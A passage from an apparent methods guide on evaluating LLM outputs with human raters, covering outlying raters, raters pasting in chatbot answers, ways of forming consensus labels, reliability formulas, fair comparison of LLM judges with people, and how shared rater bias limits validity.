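Adding spoken reasons improved the predictions, but adding interface records made them worse than using choices alone. Raters who often chose neutral or often differed from the group were the hardest to predict. When a rater disagreed with the group, the language model correctly predicted the rater's choice about 36% of the time, hardly better than guessing among three options. Overall, always predicting each rater's most common answer worked at least as well as the language model. Failure to predict an outlying rater's choices is therefore not good evidence that the rater is careless.

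He and colleagues also found that raters who chose neutral more often on one task tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. That suggests a personal style, like centrality on a scale, but only ten people did both tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Many written explanations identify a rater more reliably than one does. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), Chen, Hong and colleagues studied four people who had judged whether one human-written sentence followed from another and explained each answer. A classifier that saw one label and explanation picked the right person 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it saw 50 labels and explanations from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Researchers should therefore read many of an outlying rater's explanations before deciding that the scores follow a consistent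 principle.

People also give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions, so Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, don't ask raters for reasons. They mark which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fit a simple model for each rater that predicts "unsafe" from the concepts present. Comparing these models can show, for instance, that a rater reacts to the user's request despite instructions to judge only the response. The models predicted LLM annotators' labels with over 80% accuracy. The models show which content goes with a rater's verdicts, but not whether the rater misread the instructions or disagrees with them.

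An interview can settle that. The psychiatrist who gave nearly every response the same score for boundaries could state the rule behind those scores, which no statistic had revealed. In the invented panel, E may have misread the scale, and reversing E's scores brings E within 1.4 of D after centring. But someone who valued the opposite qualities would produce the same scores, so the quickest test is to ask E which end of the scale means best.

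The test suggested for the psychiatrists would also help to show whether E holds a minority view. If so, several other people with E's background should agree with E on new outputs more than with A, B and C.

### Raters who paste in answers from a language model

A paid rater can copy each item into a chatbot and submit its answer. It is unclear how common this is among people who rate model outputs, but none of the usual filters is likely to catch it. A good language model will pass most known-answer items, give similar answers to repeated items, and supply a fluent reason for each score.

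A rater who pastes in a model's answers may even look better than the others. In *M-GATE*, alpha between pairs of LLM judges was 0.79 to 0.84, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 between people. If two raters on a panel of five pasted in answers from similar models, they would probably agree with each other more than the other three did, and an agreement filter would probably remove someone who had done the work. Clustering could show the two as a tight pair, which would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that they had used models. Expert 2 in the hypothesis study resembled Gemini, and nothing suggests that the expert had used it.

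Records of how a rater worked are more useful for detecting chatbot use than the ratings are. Text pasted into the reason box, or a long and polished reason that appears within seconds, is hard to explain any other way. A sudden change in writing style is also a sign, though a weaker one, because people's explanations are stable over many items. Researchers can also ask raters to discuss a few of their scores afterwards. Explicitly forbidding chatbots in the instructions helps too, because some raters will otherwise assume they are allowed.

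The damage is greatest when the ratings are meant to check an LLM judge. If a similar model produced the supposedly human labels, the judge will appear to match people when it only matches that model.

### Removing, reweighting, retraining or reporting both results

Removing a rater is justified when evidence other than disagreement, such as failed control items together with impossible response times, shows that the rater didn't do the task. The researcher should set the rule for removal before seeing how it affects the results. If the panel is small, a replacement should rate all of the removed rater's items, not only the disputed ones, because a rater can agree with the panel on an item without having read it.

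Reweighting keeps every rater but counts some less. If E counted as half a rater, output 1 would have a mean of 4.0, compared with 3.8 when E counts fully and 4.25 when E is removed. This is reasonable when the weights come from repeated or known-answer items. When they come from agreement with other raters, as they effectively do in the Dawid–Skene model, dissenters lose influence as they would under removal, but the loss is harder to see.

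Retraining suits raters who misunderstood the task or the scale. Oesterling and colleagues recommend training and quality control for misunderstandings, clearer wording for ambiguous rules, and deliberation about how to include different values when raters' values differ. They admit that ambiguous rules and differing values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Training a dissenter until they match the panel would raise agreement without showing that the panel was right. Severe raters need none of these remedies if the analysis corrects for severity.

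When the cause remains unknown, as it does for E, the best option is to keep the rater and report the results with and without them. Removing E from the invented panel barely changes the ranking, since output 2 goes from leading output 1 to tying with it. But the verdict on output 4 depends on E, so the report should call it undecided. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* gives both 95.3% and 98.1%, so readers can see that its conclusion holds with either figure.

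Researchers should also publish the ratings they exclude, with an anonymous code for each rater and the reason for the exclusion. Fleisig and colleagues contacted researchers who had reported removing spammers and found that the original answers were often lost, so nobody can now check whether the removed raters were spammers or only disagreed.

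## Turning several ratings into one label, and comparing LLM judges with it

After a researcher decides whose ratings to keep, each output still has several ratings, but a leaderboard, a reward model or a test of an LLM judge usually needs a single value, called the consensus label. The method of calculating this label can change which outputs pass and can make an LLM judge look better than the people whose ratings it is supposed to match.

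### Mean, median, majority vote and discussion

The invented panel shows how far the common methods can differ. A score of 3 or higher again counts as a pass.

| Output | Scores | Mean | Median | Most common score | Raters who pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3.8 | 4 | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 5, 3, 3 | 4.0 | 4 | 3 and 5 tie | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 2, 3 | 3.4 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
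| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 4 | 2.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 4 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 5 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 |

Output 2 is best by the mean, but the median puts outputs 1, 2 and 3 level. Output 4 fails if the mean has to reach 3, yet it passes by the median and by majority vote. (Those two always give the same verdict when the number of raters is odd.)

The mean uses every score, so one mistaken rating can change it. If A had clicked 5 instead of 2 for output 5, the mean would have risen from 2.2 to 2.8, while the median would have stayed at 2. The median is more stable, but it hides real differences, such as the one between outputs 2 and 3. Majority vote suits unordered categories, but it discards the size of the majority, so outputs 2 and 4 both get the same "pass" label.

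The mean, the median and the majority vote all represent a panel poorly when it splits into opposing groups. Suppose four raters give an output 1, 1, 5 and 5. The mean is 3, a score nobody gave. The median is also 3, by the convention of taking the midpoint of the two middle scores, and a majority vote has no winner. An output that all four raters scored 3 would have the same mean and median. A fifth rater who agreed with one of the groups would move the median to 1 or 5, but the mean only to 2.6 or 3.4. The mean is still the right measure of the raters' average satisfaction, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone would find the output acceptable.

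Raters can also discuss their differences until they agree. This works well for slips and overlooked errors, since a rater who is shown a false statement they missed will usually accept the correction. But the most confident person may win, and the agreed score no longer combines independent opinions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, kept their three human coders from discussing difficult cases because coders who talk can settle on interpretations that aren't in the written instructions, and so aren't available to an LLM working from those instructions. Researchers should save raters' original scores before any discussion.

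The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution. A judge can then be compared with it directly, for example by total variation, which Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, calculate by adding up the differences between two sets of shares:

total variation = Σ |judge's share of score m − raters' share of score m|

For the split output, a judge that always answers 3 has a total variation of 2, the worst possible, although its answer equals the raters' mean. A judge that answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time has a total variation of 0.

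### How much averaging helps

Averaging makes scores more reliable because independent errors partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the example, the ICC(2,1) is 0.39 for one rater and 5 × 0.39 / (1 + 4 × 0.39) = 0.76 for the average of five. The formula follows from the variances estimated earlier. Averaging five ratings leaves the variance between outputs at 0.73 but divides the variance from raters and residual error by five, from 1.13 to 0.23, which again gives 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.23) = 0.76. Each additional rater helps less. Ten raters would reach 0.86, and it would take about 14 to reach 0.90.

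The formula holds only if the extra raters are like the existing ones and make independent errors. The example panel does not meet the first condition. Without E, the single-rater ICC is 0.70 and the average of the remaining four raters has a reliability of 0.90, so including E makes the average less reliable.

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, with language models playing both counsellor and client. The experts scored five qualities from 1 to 5. For four of them, including empathy and overall quality, the reliability of a single expert's scores was only 0.20 to 0.26, but the reliability of the average of all 15 experts' scores was 0.79 to 0.84.

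The researchers warn that the higher figures describe an incomplete table of ratings and do not directly estimate the reliability of the averages they used. Only eight to ten experts rated each session, and not always the same ones. The Spearman–Brown formula raises 0.20 and 0.26 to 0.79 and 0.84 for the whole panel of 15 experts, but only to 0.69 and 0.76 for nine, the median number per session.

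Averaging helped little with the fifth quality, how well the counsellor responded when the client argued against changing. Reliability was 0.03 for a single expert and 0.30 for the average. The experts described the simulated clients as compliant, with little resistance or ambivalence, so there was hardly anything to judge, and adding more experts would not have changed that.

Averaging also doesn't remove an error that the raters share. If everyone overrates confident answers by half a point, the average of 100 raters is half a point too high, and since the raters agree, its reliability looks excellent. Kiuchi and colleagues ran each of four LLM judges three times per session and averaged the results. Those averages were still 1.17 to 1.93 points higher than the experts' on overall quality. The experts weren't necessarily right, but repeating the ratings doesn't remove a gap of this kind.

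An average rating can also be reliable without resolving what the raters disagree about. The three psychiatrists who scored mental health responses had a single-rater ICC of 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average rating of 42 similar psychiatrists would have a reliability of 0.80, but it still wouldn't show whether a response needs a disclaimer.

### More items or more raters per item

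A project that can afford a fixed number of ratings has to divide them between items and raters. Suppose that the same k raters score all n outputs of a model and the researcher wants the model's average score. With the variances from the example, the error variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error, is

0.73 / n + 0.23 / k + 0.90 / (n × k)

| How 60 ratings are divided | Error variance |
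|---|---|
| 60 outputs, 1 rater | 0.26 |
| 20 outputs, 3 raters | 0.13 |
| 12 outputs, 5 raters | 0.12 |
| 6 outputs, 10 raters | 0.16 |

Using one rater is a bad choice here because that person's severity affects every score. If 60 different people each rated one of 60 outputs, the error variance would be only 0.03. If the same raters scored two models and only the difference between the models mattered, the raters' general severity would mostly cancel, which favours rating many items once each. This fits the translation study described earlier, where rating more documents once gave more stable rankings than rating fewer documents twice.

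Several researchers have studied the same choice with simulations in which model A's answers come from the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's come from that distribution with noise added. A good test should find that A is closer to the raters. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to show a significant difference in mean absolute error. Few test sets are close to that large.

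The later simulations in *Forest vs Tree* were more encouraging. For each of five sets of ratings, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) lists the smallest sufficient budgets, with the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result. The figures below are for a model B with 30% noise. Only DICES contains ratings of model outputs, while the other sets contain ratings of human-written text.

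| Ratings | To compare models with the majority vote | To compare models by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES, chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code, offensive text | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
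| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend in *Building better AI benchmarks* that researchers usually add items to test whether a model matches the majority, and add raters, often more than ten per item, to test whether it reflects the range of opinion. They consider the usual one to five raters too few.

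The advice is sensible in general, but the table's largest rater counts should not be taken literally. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 per item covers a single tweet. One tweet was enough because the statistical model fitted to that dataset makes all the tweets nearly alike, and because the noise affects model B on every item. Real models tend to do better on some kinds of request than others, and eight prompts would miss most of that variation.

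The simulations also treated every rating as coming from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the same people rate many items in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They created thousands of artificial studies by resampling real ratings. In one version, they drew raters separately for each item. In the other, they kept each person's ratings together by drawing either people or whole batches of comments with the people who had rated them.

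Keeping each rater's ratings together made the evidence weaker. On the toxic comments, the budget needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings. On DICES it stayed at 5,000, but the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were equally good, rose from 0.019 to 0.045. With a smaller difference between the models, accuracy on DICES was significant at 25,000 ratings without this grouping, but not even at 50,000 with it. The evidence weakens because ignoring shared raters understates the error. In the example of twelve outputs with five raters each, the error variance is 0.12 if the same five people rate everything, but a researcher who assumed 60 different people would calculate 0.08 and be overconfident.

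The best number of raters remains uncertain. For accuracy, it was one per item for the toxic comments in both versions and 40 for DICES. When the researchers cut DICES down to five raters, its results looked like those for the toxic comments, which suggests that the best number depends partly on how many people rated the original items. Drawing 40 raters with replacement from a pool of five adds hardly any new opinions.

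### Why an LLM judge can look better than people

Researchers often compare how well an LLM judge agrees with the consensus label to how well human raters agree with one another. This comparison favours the judge because the consensus label has less random error than any one person's ratings.

Suppose that two people's scores correlate at 0.39 and that their errors are independent. A judge exactly as good as one more person will also correlate with each of them at 0.39. But its expected correlation with the average of five people is √(r × R) = √(0.39 × 0.76) = 0.55, where r is the correlation between two people and R is the reliability of the five-person average. A paper that reported 0.55 for the judge and 0.39 for people would appear to show that the judge was better.

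He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much of this advantage remains in a fairer comparison. They reanalysed three collections of ratings from software engineering, each with the judge that the original researchers had found to be best:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each rated by three people. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people rated each message on what had changed and why, and the judge was GPT-4. The messages were human-written.
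- 124 pieces of Java code from real projects, rated for readability by nine students. The judge was Mistral Large.

For the fairer comparison, the researchers held out each rater in turn and measured how well that rater agreed with the median of the others. They also grouped the items by how much the raters agreed. For code summaries, consensus was high if all three scores matched, partial if two matched and low if none did. For commit messages, it was high if all six scores matched, partial if they spanned one point and low if they spanned more. Low-consensus items made up 3% to 50% of the items, depending on the set. The figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha.

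| Items | People with one another | Held-out person with the others' median | Judge with the panel's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries (Java), content, all | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Low consensus only | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Code summaries (Python), content, all | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Low consensus only | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, what changed, all | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
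| Low consensus only | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Commit messages, why, all | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Low consensus only | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Readability, all | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Low consensus only | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0.08 |

Over all items, the usual comparison would have put the judge ahead of people on two questions, the reason for a change and readability. The held-out person did better than the judge on both, although the difference for readability was not significant. On contested explanations of why the code had changed, GPT-4 scored 0.24 above people's agreement with one another. In the fairer comparison, it scored only 0.06 above the held-out person, and that 0.06 could be chance.

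### Selecting items because people disagreed

The fairer comparison did not reduce GPT-4-turbo's lead on contested code summaries, which was about 0.43 in both languages. But those summaries were in the low-consensus group only because three particular raters had given three different scores, either because the summary was hard to judge or because a rater had made a mistake. Agreement among those three raters was therefore bound to be poor. The judge did not have this disadvantage because its scores played no part in the selection.

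He and colleagues tested this explanation by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and compared the held-out rater with those two. The held-out rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Because an ordinary rater gets at least as large a lead, the model's lead is not evidence that it judges difficult summaries better than people do.

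Six people had rated each commit message, so the researchers could use three to select the contested messages and the other three to measure agreement. GPT-4's lead on the question of why the code had changed then fell to 0.03.

On high-consensus items, selection puts the judge at a disadvantage. When all the raters gave the same score, the human baseline is 1.00 by definition, and any judge will fall short of it. When the researchers instead had the remaining raters choose the high-consensus commit messages, the held-out rater's agreement was 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why, and GPT-4 was still significantly worse. On readability, however, Mistral Large's shortfall on high-consensus code dropped from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. Items for this kind of comparison should therefore always be sorted by people whose ratings are not otherwise used in it.

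Newer judges did no better overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all had significantly lower agreement than the held-out person on every question when the researchers counted all the items. The researchers used the original studies' prompts word for word, which makes the comparison with the older judges fair but may understate how well the newer ones can do. Two systems that combine several LLM agents had mixed results. On readability, both had higher agreement than the held-out person (0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40), but neither difference was significant in the main analysis.

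He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives each judge a single score. It is based on three average distances for each item: between the raters (C), between the judge and the raters (D), and between the raters and a random scorer that uses only how common each score is (D_random).

weight w = D_random − C, or 0 if that is negative

Human-Ceiling Agreement = Σ w(D_random − D) / Σ w(D_random − C)

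A judge gets 0 if it is no better than the random scorer, and 1 if it is as close to the raters as they are to one another. Suppose that all five scores are equally common overall. If every rater gave an output a 5, its C is 0 and its D_random is 2, so its weight is 2. The split output with scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 has a C of 2.67 and a D_random of 2, so its weight is 0 and the judge's score for it doesn't count.

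That is reasonable for a summary of how well a judge follows clear opinion, but it leaves out the cases where a developer may most want to know what the judge does. The researchers recommend publishing the score next to the results for each level of consensus. They also caution that a score above 1 doesn't establish better judgement. If three raters give a 2, a 3 and a 4, their ratings differ from each other by 1.33 points on average, while a judge that gives a safe 3 differs from them by 0.67 on average.

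### When more than one rating is defensible

So far the comparison has assumed that the consensus label is a sensible target. Guerdan and colleagues question this for items with rating indeterminacy, meaning that more than one rating is defensible. Suppose the panel from the first section is asked whether a response is toxic, and 80% of raters accept Yes but 60% pick No when they can give only one answer. The majority label is No, so a judge that answers Yes is counted as wrong. But if the developer's policy is to block any response that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, that judge makes the correct decision, because 80% accept Yes.

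The ranking of judges can therefore depend on how people and judges resolve doubtful cases when the form allows only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial language models that rated toxicity in Civil Comments, a collection of human-written online comments. The judge selected by the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several acceptable answers. This gap will vary with the task and the policy. The remedy is again to let raters tick every answer they find reasonable, at least for the items used to choose a judge.

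Even when each rater has one firm answer, a majority label can distort the comparison. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) imagine that 60% of people would say yes to each item. A classifier that always says yes will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. It will agree with the majority vote of three people about 65% of the time, of five people about 68%, and of a very large panel nearly 100%. Its score rises with the size of the panel, even though the classifier and the people stay the same.

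The distortion can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose everyone would fail 40 of 100 outputs, and 55% of people would pass each of the other 60. Judge X fails everything and judge Y passes everything. X matches the majority vote of a large panel on 40 outputs, and Y matches it on 60. But X agrees with individual people 67% of the time and Y only 33%, because everyone agrees with X on the first 40 outputs and 45% of people agree with it on each of the rest. Resnick and colleagues sum up their advice as "average the scores, don't score against the average label".

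They say that scoring against individual raters makes sense only if there is no single correct answer, or if getting an obvious case wrong is worse than getting a borderline one wrong. If there is a correct answer and every mistake does the same harm, as when a patient has a tumour that a scan could reveal, the judge should be tested against the correct answers. They prove that when those answers are unavailable, no panel size guarantees the right score. A larger panel can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.

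### Human agreement as a benchmark

If people disagree because the items are ambiguous, LLM judges should disagree with people on the same items. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by repeating tasks from 14 political science studies that classified human-written texts. The three researchers, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers followed the same written instructions to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was about taxes. The researchers and the models each labelled 100 texts per study, and the crowd workers labelled 20.

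| Average Krippendorff's α | Between the three researchers | Between each model and the researchers, without the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models agreed more with people where people agreed more with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" in this kind of work.

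Part of the pattern has simpler causes. In three of the seven lower-agreement studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, which lowers alpha for both people and models. Dividing the studies by human agreement also creates a selection effect like the one in the software ratings. Studies in which the three people happened to agree poorly go into the lower group, so models tend to look a little better than people there. The opposite happens in the higher group.

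The evidence from individual texts is stronger because the researchers sorted the texts by whether two people agreed, then compared each model with the third person, whose rating had not been used in the sorting. In the higher-agreement studies, the models matched the third person on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and on 66% where they did not. In the lower-agreement studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that people disagreed on.

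Unclear instructions were one cause. In the study on adversaries' domestic politics, the researchers wrote more detailed rules, with guidance for mixed cases, and the people and models labelled the texts again. Agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with them reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. Since the three people had already seen the texts and developed the new rules themselves, some of their improvement may not carry over to other raters.

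These results look more favourable to LLM judges than those from software engineering, but the tasks differ. Deciding whether a text mentions taxes is easier to specify than scoring a summary's fluency on a five-point scale. Nakamura and colleagues also gave their raters no training or practice round, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Their models matched people working from written instructions alone, which is a lower standard than matching a calibrated expert panel.

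A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although human agreement is often called a ceiling for judges. In the pass-or-fail version of the invented table, two raters agree 63% of the time. A judge that gave the majority verdict on all six outputs would agree with individual raters 80% of the time, the highest rate any set of verdicts could reach. A judge at 70% would therefore be above the human level but still 10 points below the maximum. Part of the gap between 63% and 80% arises because each rater's own vote helps to decide the majority, which is another reason to hold raters out.

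Resnick and colleagues offer a more informative benchmark, rater equivalence, which is the size of the smallest human panel that would do better than the judge. With the reliability of 0.39 used above, one person's scores should correlate with another person's at 0.39. The average of two people's scores should correlate with another person's at 0.47, and the average of three at 0.51. A judge that correlates with individual people at 0.50 has a rater equivalence of three, because it does better than a panel of two but not a panel of three. A developer who currently pays one rater per output could reasonably consider using this judge if its errors are no more harmful than a person's. A developer who averages five raters would lose accuracy by switching to it.

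## What agreement shows about validity, and what it does not

Comparing an LLM judge with a human panel is only useful if the panel's ratings are right, and often the main evidence for that is that the raters agreed. The argument from agreement to validity goes like this:

1. Different raters gave similar ratings to the same outputs.
2. The ratings match more often than chance would explain, so the raters must have had something in common.
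3. What they had in common was that they recognised the quality of the outputs.
4. Therefore the ratings are right.

Agreement coefficients support the first two steps but not the third. The raters might also agree because they share a liking for long answers, a trainer who misread the rubric, or a habit of not checking references. To rule this out, the argument must also assume that the raters' errors are independent, meaning that when one rater is wrong about an output, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it in the same way.

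Raters who agree more often can be right less often when they agree. Suppose that two raters each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of outputs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the outputs, and 94% of their shared verdicts are right. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every output, but only 80% of their shared verdicts are right.

Agreement between independent raters does not show that their verdict is right if most people would get the answer wrong. For example, if a fault is so well hidden that each rater gives the right verdict only 40% of the time, two independent raters will agree on 52% of such outputs, and 69% of their shared verdicts will be wrong.

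Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, the majority of a large enough panel is almost certain to be right if every voter is right more often than not and votes independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine LLM judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 pairs of human-written sentences. They were right on 90.9% of those pairs and wrong on the other 29, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 people, so the 29 errors exclude any that the judges shared with most people.

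### The square-root limit

Test theory, the statistics behind school exams and personality tests, puts a limit on how valid ratings can be, given their reliability. It treats each score as a sum:

score = true score + random error

If R is the reliability of the scores, and the random error has nothing to do with quality, then

correlation(score, quality) = √R × correlation(true score, quality)

A correlation can't be higher than 1, so the correlation between the ratings and quality can't be higher than √R, where R is the reliability of the ratings. In the invented panel, this limit is 0.62 for a single rater, with a reliability of 0.39, and 0.87 for the five-rater average, with a reliability of 0.76.

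Reliability sets an upper limit on how strongly ratings can correlate with quality, but high reliability doesn't guarantee a high correlation. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* explains that scores reach the limit only if the true score and what they are meant to predict are the same, and that the correlation is usually much lower in practice.

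The term "true score" is misleading because it means the average score that endless repetition would produce, whether or not that average is correct. A chapter from the Personality Project gives the example of students who toss a coin and then add a year to their age or subtract one. Every answer is wrong, but the average of many answers is close to the student's real age because the errors cancel. The chapter contrasts this with sorting young chickens by sex, where any error is towards the other sex, so the errors don't average out to zero. Similarly, when raters all overlook the same false statement, their errors don't cancel. Their average settles on a stable score that is too high but is still the "true score" in test theory.

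Researchers can estimate a similar limit for automatic judges. *Rho-Perfect* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the highest correlation a model could have with average human ratings, and shows that the square of this estimate approximates the correlation between two similar rounds of rating. If two rounds correlate at 0.64, for example, the best possible model would correlate with the average ratings from either round at about 0.80. But a model that reached this limit would also reproduce the raters' shared mistakes.

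### A model with shared bias

A shared bias is an error that raters make in common, which raises their agreement without making them right. Adding it to the model splits the true score into two parts:

rating = true quality + shared bias + individual error

Here the bias varies from output to output. It could be, for example, the extra credit that every rater gives to an answer for sounding confident. Suppose that the three parts are independent and have variances of 1, 1 and 2. Any stable difference between outputs counts towards reliability, so the bias counts too. For the average of k raters,

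reliability = 2 / (2 + 2/k)

correlation with quality = 1 / √(2 + 2/k)

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Square-root limit | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Going from ten raters to a hundred makes the ratings almost perfectly reliable, but it barely raises their correlation with quality, which can never exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71.

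A researcher who chooses between panels of raters by their reliability can pick the worse one. If the raters lost their shared bias and nothing else changed, the reliability of ten raters would fall from 0.91 to 0.83, while their correlation with quality would rise from 0.67 to 0.91.

More ratings of the same kind can't reveal a shared bias, because a panel without one, judging outputs whose quality had a variance of 2 instead of 1, would produce the same variances and correlations between raters. Its ten-rater average would correlate with quality at 0.95. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives a similar example about benchmarks. A coding test can rank models the same way every time and pass every check of internal consistency, even though the top models have merely memorised the answers from a tutorial website.

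The figure of 0.71 holds only if bias and quality are unrelated. If confident answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between bias and quality, the highest possible correlation rises to 0.87. If confident answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.50. A bias that is the same for every output, such as rating each one half a point too high, doesn't affect these correlations, but it can let outputs pass that should fail.

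### If only E checked the sources

In the invented panel, rater E gave low scores to outputs 1 and 2, which A, B and C liked best. Suppose that both outputs cite sources that don't exist, and that only E looked them up. Suppose also that citing nonexistent sources makes an output worth a 1, and that A and B, whose scores for the other four outputs matched each other, scored those four correctly.

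| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Average of A to D | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | −0.06 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.42 |

Without E, the panel's average has a reliability of 0.90, so its correlation with quality can be at most about 0.95, the square root of 0.90. The actual correlation is slightly negative. A, B, C and D agree about how outputs 1 and 2 read, but none of them has evidence about whether the sources exist, so their agreement isn't evidence that E is wrong about that.

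E still isn't a very good rater. E gave output 2 a 3 despite knowing about the invented sources, and gave output 5 a 4 when it deserved a 2. But looking up the sources would show within minutes that outputs 1 and 2 don't deserve their high scores, which no calculation on the 30 scores could show.

### Two reliable panels that measured different things

Real panels can also be reliable without being valid. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses evidence from SummEval, the collection of machine-written summaries that Cong and colleagues used to compare people with LLM judges. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored the same 1,600 summaries on the same four qualities.

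| Quality | Reliability of the experts' average | Reliability of the crowd's average | Correlation between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

If both panels had measured coherence with only random error, their averages would have correlated at about √(0.79 × 0.83), or 0.81. So at least one panel was measuring something other than coherence, although either reliability figure alone would have seemed reassuring.

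The crowd's ratings were useless for comparing the 16 summarisation systems. Differences between the systems explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd's average scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Differences between the source articles explained 11% to 16% of the crowd's variation, so most of what the crowd workers agreed about remains unexplained. Narayanan rules out summary length as the explanation, and finds that a general impression of quality influencing every score can't account for it.

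None of this proves that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second. Their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, either because they corrected real mistakes or because they gave way to one another. In the first round, when they worked separately, they agreed less than the crowd workers did (0.49), so a researcher choosing between the panels by first-round alpha would have picked the crowd.

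Whether an LLM judge agrees with human raters can also depend on which humans the researcher asks. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes score the same summaries. Their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, but their correlation with the crowd never passed 0.053.

### Features that raters reward in common

A confident tone is one of the best-documented sources of shared bias. The early evidence comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), which used models that are now several generations old. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 examples for comparison.

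The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the more assertive answers. The rate at which they reported these errors was about 5 percentage points lower than the researchers' for cautious answers, 16 points lower for ordinary ones and 22 points lower for assertive ones. Inconsistencies with the request showed the same pattern. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this could partly be because better answers tend to sound more assertive.

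These raters weren't careless, since when the researchers inserted responses that belonged to a different prompt, the raters scored them lower than the genuine response over 97% of the time. Their agreement about factual errors, an AC1 of 0.64, would also be respectable in many papers. The main weakness is that the researchers provided the reference answers and knew what they were looking for.

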